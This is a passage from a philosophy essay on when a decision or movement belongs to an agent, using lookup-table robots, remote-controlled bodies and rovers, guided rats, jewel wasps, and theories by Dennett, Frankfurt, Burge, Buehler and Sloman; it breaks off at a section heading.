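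A narrower answer may be enough for decisions. When the lookup-table rover finds the entry "turn left twenty degrees", nothing on board compares turning left with turning right or stopping for the night. An engineer made that comparison beforehand, or nobody did if the table came from a cosmic accident. Block's own machine does select among several recorded conversations, but it selects at random, regardless of any feature of the replies.

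Sloman objects instead that we cannot rely on a table to deal with the unanticipated. It may pass every test we give it and still fail unexpectedly later, because no finite set of tests establishes the abilities needed for a wider range of situations. Many true statements about what we would do in other circumstances would be false of the table. This objection applies to any table that somebody could build, but not to Block's machine during its hour, since he stipulates that the programmers anticipated everything. The two arguments are also related, because a system that compares options can deal with a combination that nobody listed, while a table with no entry for that combination has no other way to work out a response.

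### A body controlled from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a system that is controlled remotely and runs on stored answers. The Body, as Byrne describes the case in *Interpretivism*, is a living human body without a brain. A computer on Mars controls it using a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given any past history and current stimulation. The Body therefore behaves as a person would in all circumstances. Peacocke concludes that it "is just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

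Byrne finds it debatable whether The Body lacks beliefs, but he argues that the Martians and the distance don't matter to that verdict, despite what the word "marionette" suggests. If we shrink the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside The Body's skull, our considered opinion of The Body's mental life ought to stay the same. That seems right, and the result is simply Block's robot. Anyone who denies that The Body has beliefs should therefore base the denial on the list of stored answers.

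If a Martian watches through The Body's eyes and chooses each of its movements, as a puppeteer does with a marionette, plenty of thinking goes on. That thinking responds to what is in front of The Body at that moment, but it is the Martian's. The Martian can make The Body ask for tea without wanting any, and it can get bored and leave The Body standing in the kitchen. Sloman makes a related point about Searle's Chinese room. The machine's computations there depend on the co-operation of a person who carries out millions of steps, and tiredness, boredom or "cussedness" could easily interfere.

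If a human operator produces a machine's answers, they are not the machine's own, even when the operator is inside it. Block mentions an infamous "machine" of long ago in which a very small man sat hidden, listened to the questions and produced the answers.

### Dennett's brain in Houston

*Where Am I?* (Dennett 1978) tells the opposite story, in which the remote controller is the person's own brain. The Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead lodged a mile under Tulsa. Its radiation damages only brain tissue, so surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. They replace each severed nerve connection with a pair of radio transceivers, one on the brain and one in the empty skull. They call this "a mere stretching of the nerves", arguing that moving a brain an inch within the skull would not impair anyone's mind and that radio links only make the nerves indefinitely elastic.

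After the operation, Dennett stands in front of the vat and looks at his own brain. When he turns off the brain's output transmitter, he slumps into the technicians' arms. He tries to think "here I am, suspended in a bubbling fluid" but cannot make himself believe it. The rest of the story is mostly about where he is. He wonders whether robbing a bank in California would make him a California felon with an out-of-state brain or a Texas felon operating an accomplice by remote control. He considers whether he is where his body is, where his brain is, or where his point of view is, and none of these answers quite satisfies him.

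Yet Dennett never wonders who is doing the thinking. He can doubt whether the robber is in California or Texas without doubting that Dennett robbed the bank. Where a decision takes place is therefore a separate question from whose decision it is, and a strange answer to one does not cast doubt on the answer to the other.

Dennett's story also gives him two kinds of radio link to Houston while he is under Tulsa, though he does not dwell on the comparison. Transceivers carry signals between his brain and his body. He also has an ordinary radio, over which he reports what he finds and the control centre sends instructions for dismantling the vehicle that carried the warhead. Both signals travel the same few hundred miles and affect what his hands do. But he hears the instructions as advice from other people, which he could question or ignore, whereas he cannot ignore his own brain because he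 would need it to do the ignoring.

Distance does impair him, because radio signals take time. Once brain and body are more than a few miles apart, he can hardly track a moving object with his eyes, and he can't hit a slow curve ball as he used to. These are losses of skill, like clumsiness in someone with slow nerves, and he is still the one swinging the bat. A broken connection is more serious. Under Tulsa the links fail one after another until he is deaf, mute and blind, and finally he finds himself disembodied in Houston. His body still breathes, but nothing it does after that is his action.

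### When a controller is the system's own

These cases rule out several simple principles.

| Case | Where the controller is | How it selects a movement | Whose decision it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's robot | Inside the body | Finds a stored entry | Nobody's at the time |
| Peacocke's Body | On Mars | Finds a stored entry | Nobody's at the time |
| The Body with a live puppeteer | On Mars | A Martian thinks about it | The Martian's |
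| Dennett under Tulsa | In Houston | His brain thinks about it | Dennett's |

The most natural principle, that a decision is a system's own if it happens inside the system's body, fails in both directions. Dennett's brain makes the system's own decisions from outside its body, and the man hidden in the cabinet makes decisions inside the machine that are not the machine's own. Requiring the controller to work out its response to present conditions rightly excludes the stored list, but it admits the live puppeteer, who works everything out. If we also required that no other agent had a hand in the controller, a machine built to learn would never make a decision of its own, and neither, perhaps, would a child whose parents had taught it well. The tape made by cosmic accident would meet this added requirement.

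Dennett's brain differs from the Martian in that it does not belong to anybody else. Belonging is a vague idea, but we can test it by imagining a replacement. If a second Martian takes over at the end of a shift, The Body has a new operator, and the first Martian goes home with its memories and plans intact. If surgeons put someone else's brain in the Houston vat, Dennett loses his body to another person rather than gaining a new operator. Dennett makes the same point when he remarks that in a brain transplant one would want to be the donor, not the recipient.

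The test gives an uncertain answer in some cases. A Martian might never have had a body of its own, have seen the world only through The Body's eyes since infancy, and care only about what happens to The Body. There would be little reason to call this Martian a puppeteer, and it is hard to see how it would differ from the brain in Houston except in its origin. If so, control by another agent disqualifies a system only when the controller really is another agent, with a point of view and concerns separate from those of the body it controls. That separateness can diminish gradually, so there may be no sharp line.

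Dennett's story also includes workers who handle dangerous materials through mechanical arms. They can feel the weight and slipperiness of the containers through the metal fingers, and for a moment it is as if they were inside the isolation chamber. The arms make no decisions, but the worker and the arms together form a system that makes its own. Philosophers who think a mind can extend into a person's tools would also count the arms as part of the agent. Either way, a claim about who decides has to specify which system it is about.

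### Rats guided through electrodes

Real animals are less clear-cut cases than Martians. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had guided five rats by remote control. They implanted electrodes in the parts of each rat's brain that receive signals from its left and right whiskers, and another in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that rats will work to have stimulated. Each rat wore a small backpack with a receiver, and an operator sent commands from a laptop up to 500 metres away.

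Training began in a maze. The operator stimulated the whisker area for one side, and if the rat turned to that side, it received a reward pulse. In open surroundings, the rats still turned as cued, and reward pulses also kept them moving forward. The operators steered them through pipes, along ledges, over piles of rubble and across brightly lit open ground, which rats normally avoid.

The pulses did not move the rat's legs directly. The rat still gathered information through its eyes, feet and real whiskers, and judged whether a slab of concrete would hold it. It used that information to place its paws and keep its balance, while the operator knew nothing about its footing or balance. The operator made most of the decisions about the route, but did so by influencing the rat's own preferences. The rat had even learned to use the cue. In Dretske's terms, the state that the electrode produced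 came to control turning because turning to that side had brought a reward, so that state plausibly meant something to the rat.

This makes the guided rat more like Dennett listening to his ordinary radio than like a body with a Martian at the controls. But Dennett could ask why he should cut a particular wire, while the rat had only the reward pulse, which the operator could deliver whether or not there was anything good at the end of the ledge. A shepherd's dog also follows a whistle, but it can see the sheep. How free the rat was to ignore a cue depends on how strongly the reward drew it, and we cannot tell that from successful runs.

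### The jewel wasp and the cockroach

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, interferes at a different point. It stings a cockroach first in the thorax, which briefly paralyses the front legs, and then in the head. In 2003 Gal Haspel, Lior Ann Rosenberg and Frederic Libersat traced radioactively labelled venom into the nerve centres of the cockroach's head, including its brain. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then becomes sluggish for days. The wasp leads the cockroach by an antenna to a burrow, and the cockroach walks there on its own legs. The wasp then lays an egg on it and seals the entrance. The larva later eats the cockroach alive.

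In 2008, Ram Gal and Libersat found that stung cockroaches rarely walked spontaneously and needed a stronger electric shock than healthy ones to start walking. In water, they made normal swimming movements but gave up sooner. Their muscles and leg coordination therefore still worked, and Gal and Libersat concluded that the venom reduces the drive to walk.

The stung cockroach still acquires information, since touch and tugging affect it, and it uses information from its legs to coordinate its steps. It is harder to tell whether it still assesses a shock as something to escape from. It might feel the shock as before but lack the drive to act on it, or the shock might matter less to it. The sting clearly damages its ability to start walking in response to the information it has. The wasp then pulls the cockroach, which determines when and in what direction it walks.

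The venom does not transmit the wasp's decisions to the cockroach, as the Martian's signals transmit decisions to The Body. It removes a capacity, and a stung cockroach that the wasp abandoned would mostly just stay where it was. So an animal can lose control over whether to walk without anybody else gaining it. The rat's operator depends on the rat's wanting things, while the wasp gets its way because the cockroach has largely stopped wanting to go anywhere. (It may be generous to speak of a cockroach's deciding or wanting even before the sting, but something in it used to start the walking, and afterwards that something rarely does.)

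### The remotely operated rover and the lookup-table rover

The remotely operated rover does much less for itself than the guided rat. It acquires information by photographing the rock, but people on Earth assess the picture and decide what to do. The rover's wheels respond to the command, not to the rock, so they would turn the same way if the operators had mistaken a shadow for a rock. A rat cued to turn left still finds its own footing. A rover that is sent only a destination and picks its own way there, as Perseverance does, is closer to the rat. Robots that call a human helper only when they get stuck also combine their own control with human control.

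The decision is not this rover's own because its controllers are other people. They change shifts, they have purposes that have nothing to do with the rover, and they could resign without the rover losing any memories, because the memories that guide it are theirs. Distance and delay do not explain why the decision belongs to them. A twenty-five-minute exchange of signals makes the rover drive slowly, just as the shorter delays Dennett describes make for bad batting.

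Suppose instead that engineers took the route-planning program out of the integrated rover and ran it on a dedicated computer in California. If the radio link carried all the same signals, this would be the rover's equivalent of the vat in Houston. The program would compare the options exactly as it did on board, for the same vehicle, so it would be arbitrary to say that the rover had stopped comparing them because the program had moved. The computer in California would then be part of the rover, and it would be wrong to draw the natural boundary around only the vehicle and whatever travels with it.

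The remotely operated rover fails because it carries out somebody else's decision, but the lookup-table rover fails for a different reason. No other agent controls it on Mars, and it acquires and uses information without help. But it does not compare going left with anything else. The engineers did that earlier, and nobody is making the decision at the moment the rover turns. The rover would work the same way if the engineers had never existed and the table had come about by chance.

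## What the whole individual does and what its parts do

When a dog walks out of a dark shed into sunshine, its pupils narrow and it may trot into the shade. Both are responses to the same light, and nobody outside the dog does either. The dog trots into the shade, but we would hardly say that it narrows its own pupils. So even when no operator or stored answer is involved, it can be unclear whether an animal did something or only a part of it did.

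### Persons, brains and Bennett and Hacker's charge

Daniel Dennett introduced the usual terms for this distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). A woman touches a hot stove, snatches her hand away and explains that it hurt. Her answer is complete as an account of *her*, since she did nothing further in order to feel the pain. A physiologist can also explain the movement by describing how receptors in the skin respond to heat, nerve fibres fire and muscles contract. Dennett called the woman's explanation *personal level* and the physiologist's *sub-personal level*. Pain appears only in the personal-level explanation, because nerve fibres do not feel pain.

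The distinction between what the whole individual does and what its parts do applies to animals as well as people. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, suggests how to recognise reasons at "the personal or animal level". At this level, an animal's response depends on what it intends as well as what it perceives, so the same perception can lead to different responses. The animal can also try one means to an end, fail, and try another. A dog that smells a rabbit may follow the scent or, if its owner calls, leave it, and if a fence blocks the way it may dig. Its pupils, by contrast, narrow in bright light whatever it intends to do.

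The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that brain scientists ignore this distinction all the time. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they collected passages in which eminent scientists describe the brain as believing, interpreting, guessing and deciding. Francis Crick, for example, wrote that what we see is what our brain believes is there. Bennett and Hacker called this the *mereological fallacy*, after the study of parts and wholes, because it says of a part what makes sense only when said of the whole animal. They relied on a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or to be blind. We can tell that a dog is deciding between two doors because it looks from one to the other and hesitates, which a brain can't do. Bennett and Hacker held that "the brain decides" is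 meaningless rather than false. They accepted that a dog needs its brain to decide, just as an aeroplane needs its engines to fly even though the engines do not fly.

Dennett replied that he had made much the same distinction in 1969, and agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But he thought that parts can have them in a weaker sense, as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without knowing much about what doctors are. A part of the visual system may classify something as an edge on faint evidence and drop that classification when better evidence arrives, which is enough like guessing for the word to be useful. Scientists can then explain this guessing in terms of simpler and simpler parts, until they reach some that a plain mechanism could replace.

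Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker had confused our evidence for mental states with the states themselves. A completely paralysed man may be in pain without showing it, and Searle held that this pain is a process in the man's brain.

Neither reply removes the need to distinguish the dog from its parts. If Dennett is right, a dog's visual system can sort of decide that there is an edge in front of the dog, but that does not mean the dog has decided anything. Even if Searle is right about where thinking takes place, it does not follow that the brain is the thinker, just as Dennett's decisions remained his when his brain was in Houston. But Bennett and Hacker's appeal to behaviour does not explain the difference, because we can observe a dog's pupils narrowing, which is a response of one part, as easily as we can observe the whole dog walking into the shade.

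### The man in the room and the room

The best-known argument about a whole and its parts concerns Searle's Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook for choosing which characters to send out in reply to those that come in. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, so he concludes that the computer would understand no more Chinese than he does.

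According to the *systems reply*, Searle in effect expects a part to have the understanding that only the whole could have. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook, boxes and scrap paper.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. Every part of the system is now inside him, and he still does not understand any Chinese. Searle thought it followed that the system doesn't either.

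But this needs an inference from the man to a system inside him, and the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that inferences from whole to part are unreliable. A woman who never learned trigonometry can't calculate distances from the angle between her eyes, but her visual system may do so. Searle's original story needs an inference from part to whole, because there the man is part of the system, and that form of argument isn't valid in general either.

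This defends the systems reply without showing that the system understands anything. Searle objected that if taking in and putting out information made something a mind, his stomach might have one. He also noted that the part of him that handles English connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese connects characters only with other characters. The missing connections also affect what he does. Suppose somebody passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. The man follows the rules and produces a suitably alarmed reply, but he doesn't leave. If something in the room understood the warning, it had no influence on his movements. Even a supporter of the systems reply should therefore say that the man's head contains two poorly connected systems, and that the one that handles the warning doesn't decide when he leaves.

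### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt raised the corresponding question about action in "The Problem of Action" (1978). A spider walks along the ground. Then a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them so that they move in a similar pattern and carry the spider along. In the second case the spider's legs move, but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt asked what this difference consists in, both for spiders and for people.

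The standard answer at the time was that a movement is an action if a suitable intention, or a belief and a desire, causes it. Frankfurt thought this could not be the whole answer, since spiders act without having intentions of the human kind. The standard answer also misclassifies some human movements. *Agentially Controlled Action* retells a case in which a mountaineer, tired of holding the rope that keeps his friend from falling, forms the intention to let go. The intention horrifies him so much that he trembles and loses his grip. His intention caused his hand to open, but he did not let his friend fall in the way he would have by opening it deliberately.

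Frankfurt looked at what happens during a movement rather than before it. He proposed that behaviour is purposive if adjustments make up for whatever would otherwise disturb its course, and if what explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. When a spider's foot slips on a wet leaf, the spider shifts its weight to its other legs. The wet leaf explains the slip but not the shift in weight, which comes from the spider.

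The pupils of the eye also pass this test, because they keep adjusting as the light changes. So Frankfurt added that in action the guidance must come from the agent, and not merely from a mechanism inside the agent that we cannot identify with the agent. Aguilar (2021) points out that much depends on this condition, because Frankfurt identifies agency itself with a form of guidance, so that a man is the agent of his movements just when he guides them. The theory therefore needs an account of when guidance belongs to the agent, but Frankfurt mostly offers clear examples instead.

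One of those examples suggests that guidance may require no activity. A driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and touches neither the brake nor the wheel. Frankfurt thought she still guides the car, because she is ready to step in if something goes wrong.

*Agentially Controlled Action* objects that people are also ready to intervene when they breathe. In ordinary breathing, sensors in the brainstem and the large arteries detect the state of the blood, and a centre in the brainstem adjusts the diaphragm and rib muscles. When this is not enough, as after a sprint, the person feels short of breath and deliberately breathes more deeply, using the same muscles. If readiness to intervene were sufficient, all our breathing would be action, perhaps even in our sleep. Some defenders of Frankfurt's idea reply that control over breathing is too limited to count, since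 nobody can hold their breath indefinitely. But nobody can hold an arm up indefinitely either, and people with a phobia of swallowing can suppress that reflex for long periods.

The paper concludes that agents must intervene, though often in small ways. The coasting driver watches the road and keeps deciding not to brake, and if she closed her eyes and thought about an argument at work, she would no longer be in control. This is plausible for a driver, but less so for someone who walks home deep in thought, taking every correct turning while hardly noticing the street. To explain the difference between the two ways of breathing, the paper also notes that deliberate breathing involves the motor cortex, while ordinary breathing can rely on the brainstem. But both the cortex and the brainstem are parts of the person, so we still need a reason to count what the cortex does, and not what the brainstem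 does, as the person's doing.

### Burge's central capacities

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, looks for such a reason by starting with much simpler creatures. He thinks even a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs, acts when it swims or eats, though it has no beliefs or intentions. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes Burge's description of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism, issuing from the individual's central behavioral capacities".

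The phrase "by the whole organism" excludes processes that belong only to a part. When a woman turns her head towards a noise, the turn is hers, but the tiny jumps her eyes make during it belong to the system that moves them. Shivering is harder to exclude, because the whole body shivers and does so for a purpose. Burge classes shivering, coughing and sneezing as passive because they do not come from central capacities. He also classes an animal's freezing in alarm as passive, because he thinks the reaction shuts those capacities down.

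The crucial question is therefore what makes a capacity central. In larger animals, Burge says, the distinction corresponds roughly to what the central nervous system controls and what it does not. He looks for a similar distinction in the paramecium. The whole animal eats when it turns its body to bring its mouth towards food, but only a part is at work when its gullet widens or proteins pass through its membrane. He offers this as a guide to the examples, not a definition.

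Pollon argues that the guide does not separate the examples. The central nervous system controls shivering from the hypothalamus, coughing from the brainstem and sneezing mainly from the medulla, so the guide would count them all as actions. It works no better for single-celled organisms, because the nucleus regulates almost everything in the cell, including digestion, but does not directly steer its swimming. In many swimming algae, light sets off a flow of charged particles through the membrane, which changes the beat of the whip-like hairs that propel the cell. Control is spread over the cell, with no obvious counterpart to a brain. Burge could answer that the examples come first and that biologists will eventually discover what they have in common. Pollon replies that this would make the account trivial, because no discovery could count against it.

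The objection succeeds if "central" means "inside the brain", but Burge could mean a role rather than a location. The circuit that makes a dog shiver lies deep in its brain, yet it responds mostly to temperature and depends little on whether the dog is stalking a rabbit or greeting its owner. It would not be central in this second sense because it lacks access to the rest of the dog's information and aims. This reading fits Burge's emphasis on coordination, but it needs an account of the central role that doesn't rely on first deciding which behaviours are actions.

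Pollon's own proposal gives one example of such a role. The water flea *Daphnia* moves up and down in a lake each day, and Pollon argues that it heads for the best overall place given several competing needs. He counts such movement as the most basic form of agency. A strength of the proposal is that an animal can be in only one place at a time, so it has to balance its needs for food, safety and suitable light. However, a person who does a sum in her head acts without going anywhere, so movement cannot be a general account of what an individual does.

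### Fulda on bacteria

Some philosophers would stop looking for a controller. Fermín Fulda argues for this using bacteria in "Natural Agency: The Case of Bacterial Cognition" (2017). *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If there is more food around it than a few seconds earlier, it tumbles less often, so it tends to drift towards food without choosing a direction.

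Some researchers describe this as a simple form of cognition, because the behaviour is flexible and serves the bacterium's needs. Fulda thinks they wrongly assume that only something like thinking could explain purposive behaviour. In his view, agency is a whole organism's capacity to respond to its surroundings as opportunities for, or obstacles to, its goals. We identify it by how the organism's behaviour relates to those surroundings, not by a special mechanism inside it, so bacteria can be agents without thinking.

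Fulda's account avoids the search that made Burge's analogy fail, but it doesn't deal well with parts that behave like organisms. A film that David Rogers made in the 1950s shows a white blood cell crawling after a bacterium among red cells, changing course whenever the bacterium does. The white cell looks at least as much like an agent as its prey by Fulda's standard, and perhaps it is one. But when such a cell hunts down a bacterium in somebody's thumb, that person has not hunted anything. We may be able to use Fulda's account to recognize that an agent is present, but not to determine whose action it is when one agent contains others.

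We also credit the whole cell with swimming towards food partly because of how its parts are connected. Its receptors for different substances act on a shared set of signalling proteins, which determine how often it tumbles. An attractive chemical and a repellent one can therefore have opposing effects on these proteins, and the cell makes a single response to both. If each receptor controlled its own tail, we would have less reason to attribute the behaviour to the whole bacterium.

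### Buehler's two constraints

In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler uses experimental psychology to try to answer Frankfurt's question. He holds that any account of agency should cover all agents, from people to spiders, and explain when the guidance of a process belongs to the whole individual.

Buehler argues that existing theories fail one or the other. Theories that require an agent to reflect on its motives, to be answerable for what it does, or to form an intention leave out ants and probably sharks. A theory that requires only a representation of a goal covers more animals. But when a woman reaches for an apple, her motor system represents goals for bending each finger and turning her wrist, and these goals belong to the motor system rather than to her. It is also not enough for a state to be hers. Her general commitment to eating fruit makes her more likely to take the apple,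 but that does not mean it guides her hand. Other theories say that the agent herself causes the movement, or that she tries to make it. He finds that these theories name what is missing without explaining it.

His test case is visual attention. A macaque looking for raspberries in a bush guides its attention from one spot to the next, but if something bright suddenly appears at the edge of its view, its attention jumps there involuntarily. Psychologists explain both kinds of shift with a *priority map*, a representation of the scene that gives every location a value. Attention moves to the location with the highest value, and a sudden flash can raise a location's value independently of the animal's goals.

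Experiments show that a shift of attention can have a cause inside the individual without the individual guiding it. People who have repeatedly searched for a green diamond find green diamonds harder to ignore when they later look for a red circle. Soto and colleagues asked people to hold a red circle in memory while they searched for something else. If a red circle appeared among the other shapes, it drew their attention and slowed them down. So even a memory that people were keeping on purpose interfered with their search.

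Buehler concludes that guidance comes from *executive control*. The executive system, as psychologists describe it, coordinates information from different senses and abilities by deciding which processes get the brain's limited storage and processing capacity. It has three main functions, and he cites an experiment on visual search for each:

- *Switching* from one task to another. Walther and Fei-Fei had people alternate between finding a target in a picture and reporting the colour of its frame. Their performance on the second task suffered only when they had less than 200 milliseconds to switch.
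- *Maintaining* relevant information. Oh and Kim asked people to remember where four squares had been on a screen. While they were doing so, they searched more slowly for something else.
- *Inhibiting* distractions. Lavie and colleagues had people generate random numbers or do calculations during a search, and their attention went to irrelevant items more often.

He gives most weight to a study by Olivers and Eimer. Subjects memorised a colour, then did both a visual search and a memory test. When they could not predict which task would come first, the memorised colour influenced their search twice as much as when they could. Olivers and Eimer suggested that people who had to be ready for either task gave central resources to both representations. On this account, a memory directs attention strongly when the executive system makes it a current goal, and weakly when it is only stored.

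On this account, when the macaque looks for a raspberry, its executive system activates a stored image of one. Locations that look more like the image receive higher values on the map. If the macaque looks at the most promising location and finds a red leaf, its attention moves to the next most promising one. Once the macaque finds a good match, the executive system can switch from looking to reaching.

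Peter Fazekas objected that this is a poor sort of guidance, because attention always goes to the location with the highest value and the executive system can only improve the target's chances. He compared the system to a mountain guide who leads the party up one peak, checks whether it is the right one, and if not tries another. Buehler replied that the guide is working in fog with only a drawing of the peak, and that in the best models of visual search each look makes the next more likely to succeed. Buehler seems right, since nobody could guide a search if doing so required knowing where the target was.

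Sebastian Watzl raised a harder objection about routine actions. Someone who plays a very familiar piece on the piano may need little or no executive control. Buehler offered several possible answers and did not choose between them. Perhaps the system still plays a small part, or is available if something goes wrong. But it is also available when breathing goes wrong, so availability alone brings back the earlier problem. Perhaps the pianist needed executive control to learn the piece. That would separate playing from breathing, which nobody has to learn, but it would not cover a foal that gets up and walks within a few hours of birth.

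### Whether a central system only moves the problem

The experiments were on people, and Buehler is cautious about applying their results to other animals. Mammals and perhaps birds seem to have executive functions. Nobody knows whether spiders or sharks switch, maintain and inhibit in the relevant sense, and jellyfish may have no psychology at all. To cover such animals, he conjectures that an individual's guidance consists partly in control by its *central structures*, which integrate and coordinate the activities of its other parts. These structures need not be psychological, and may differ between kinds of creature.

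A central structure is itself only a part of the individual. If it is puzzling how a movement that my motor system produces can be mine, it may be just as puzzling how one that my executive system produces can be. Mark Fortney raised a version of this worry. The psychologist Alan Baddeley, who made the idea of a central executive influential, admitted that it was "virtually a homunculus", a little man who does whatever the rest of the theory cannot explain. Buehler answers that psychologists have since divided the executive's work into simpler functions that they can measure separately. Dennett recommended this strategy to Bennett and Hacker, and it avoids an endless series of little men. It explains how the system works, but not why the system's work counts as the individual's.

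If beliefs and desires move a person's limbs, she seems to be only the place where this happens. In *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, McAdam (2007) calls this the problem of disappearing agents and answers it by comparing an agent to a football team. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver catches it and runs into the end zone, the whole team scores, because the two players' roles make what they do count as the team's doing. Likewise, he argues, a movement caused by part of an agent counts as the whole agent's if that part's function is to produce behaviour in pursuit of the whole agent's ends.

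A useful function cannot be enough to make a part's activity the whole individual's own, since the muscles of a dog's pupil serve the dog too. For people, McAdam gives the special role to desire, whose function is to track what is good for the person in the situation and get her to pursue it. A part with that function would need information about more than one need. If a thirsty dog with a sore paw has to cross a hot yard to reach its water bowl, whatever determines whether it goes has to be sensitive to both the thirst and the paw. So McAdam's answer and Buehler's support each other. Coordination makes it possible for a part to act for the whole, and the part's function explains why its coordinating counts as the whole's own activity.

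Coordination is not enough for guidance without the right function. The Martian puppeteer receives everything that The Body sees and feels, combines it and controls every limb. Its control would be fully central, but it would serve the Martian's ends. This is consistent with Buehler's view, because he conjectures only that central control is *part* of guidance.

It is less clear whether anything central is necessary. Watzl suggested that what matters is that an individual's various states and skills are integrated, whether or not a structure does the integrating. Some animals seem to manage without such a structure. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll remarked that when a dog runs, the animal moves its legs, but when a sea urchin runs, its legs move the animal. An urchin has no brain, and its spines and tube feet respond largely on their own, although a ring of nerve links them. In the moon jellyfish,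 clusters of nerve cells around the edge of the bell each act as a pacemaker. Whichever cluster fires first makes the whole bell contract, so the bell beats as a unit without any one cluster permanently controlling it.

Buehler could call the urchin's ring of nerves a central structure, and he mentions that one might even count the outer membrane of a single-celled animal. But if a membrane is central, it is hard to see what would not be, and Pollon's complaint about triviality would apply here too. It seems better to drop the requirement of a centre and require only that information about different needs and surroundings jointly determines what the body does. An executive system is one way to meet this requirement, and the bacterium's shared signalling proteins are a much simpler way. Buehler was reluctant to rely on integration in general, because a person's metabolism also integrates activity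 in different organs and does not produce the right sort of whole. This is a good reason to think that only some kinds of coordination count. Some researchers have used numerical measures of integration to try to work out how much coordination an individual needs, and among which parts.

### The divided rover

The divided rover has no operator and no list of stored answers. Each of its three controllers corrects for disturbances, so each is purposive in Frankfurt's sense. But each is like a dog's pupil. The wheel controller responds to the bumper regardless of what is in the camera's view or how cold the rover is.

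"The rover avoided the rock" is therefore true only in the sense that part of the rover did. Bennett and Hacker warned against crediting a part with what the whole does, but the opposite mistake is tempting here. If engineers moved the wheel controller and its wheels to another vehicle, the heater and the camera would work exactly as before. The systems reply would not help, because each of the system's abilities belongs to a single controller.

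McAdam applies his account to robots, and it is more favorable to this one. The engineers gave all three controllers roles in one mission, and the wheel controller's role is to drive the vehicle, so the rover arguably moves itself. One can accept this and still deny that the rover decides whether to press on tonight. Making that decision would require weighing the photograph of the outcrop against the risk of freezing, and nothing on board has information about both. Nor can the rover give up driving to save heat, or hold the camera's view of the rock in memory until the wheels need it. It lacks anything like switching, maintaining and inhibiting among its activities, because each controller has only one activity and never stops it for the sake of another.

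In the integrated rover, the program that compares routes is also a part, and a physically small one. But its choice to stop until morning depends on the camera, the thermometer and the state of the battery, and determines what the wheels and the heater do next. That is a good reason to attribute the choice to the rover, just as going into the shade is attributed to the dog, even though engineers set the rover's weights. The same rover may also have a circuit that keeps each wheel turning at a steady speed on a slope. If the circuit works alone and uses only the wheel's own speed, its corrections belong to the circuit, however well integrated the rest of the rover is.

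## Which parts must be connected, and how closely

A sceptic could object that even if the integrated rover's program draws on information from the whole vehicle, the program alone decided that the rover should stop for the night, and the rest of the rover only supplied the numbers and carried out the decision. McAdam's problem of disappearing agents would then return, because the rover as a whole would seem to have contributed nothing.

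Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, call this *horizontal reductionism*, which credits one piece of a system with everything the system does. (Vertical reductionism instead describes the whole system in terms of something smaller, such as its atoms.) They answer that the argument works only if we can separate the piece from the rest. In a bacterium, the same food molecule can lead to different swimming when the cell's metabolic state varies. Textbooks show a single chain of signals from a food receptor to the tail because experimenters hold that state constant. Brains are even more integrated. Activity in an animal's visual cortex changes when the animal runs or even moves its face. Many regions take part in a decision at once, each altering the others until they settle into a new state together. No single part then determines what happens next, because the others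 determine what it does.

This refutes anyone who credits only the receptor and its chain of signals, but it is weaker against a sceptic who picks a larger piece, perhaps one that includes the cell's metabolism but not its machinery for repairing DNA. Dependence is also common in things that make no decisions. A torch bulb's brightness, for example, depends on the state of the battery. Integration is one of Potter and Mitchell's eight conditions for being an agent, all of them matters of degree, and they don't claim it is enough on its own. Another condition is that events must be good or bad for the system as a whole. Still, to answer the sceptic, they need to explain which dependencies count.

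### What has to be linked to what

Sloman's *Semantics in an intelligent control system* contains the beginnings of an account of how a system's parts must be connected. Researchers in artificial intelligence had mostly studied separate abilities, such as seeing or planning, and he wanted them to work out how these fit together in a complete agent with desires of its own. He thought the connections between the parts mattered more than whether each part used symbols and rules or an artificial neural network.

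Sloman's list of what an agent needs includes perception, motives, stores of information, a way to evaluate alternatives, and self-monitoring. A fox that finds a henhouse door open needs all of these. It sees the door, it is hungry, and it remembers a dog in the yard. It has to evaluate alternatives because its hunger is a reason to go in and its memory of the dog is a reason to wait. If it has waited an hour and no dog has appeared, it needs self-monitoring to notice that waiting is achieving nothing before it will try something else.

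If the fox's memory of the dog could not affect its evaluation, the fox would walk in as though there had never been a dog. If its hunger could not affect the evaluation, the open door would matter no more to it than anything else it saw. Sloman claims that mutual dependencies of this kind turn mere mechanisms into something that understands. A stored pattern is a belief about the dog because another look at the yard can correct it and because it can change what the fox does about the hens.

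That answers the sceptic better than dependence in general does. A dependency counts only if it lets the information in one part affect what another part does with its own information. The bulb's dependence on the torch's battery doesn't count, because the bulb has no information of its own.

Sloman leaves open how many such links a system needs and how strong they must be. Complete connection can't be the standard, because most of what people remember plays no part in a given decision, and people often misjudge their own motives. He expected many possible architectures, each with its own range of mental states, so he probably would not have wanted a single threshold. His list also doesn't restrict where the parts are, so if an agent needs a store of information that its perception can correct and its motives can draw on, a notebook might serve.

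### Parts outside the body

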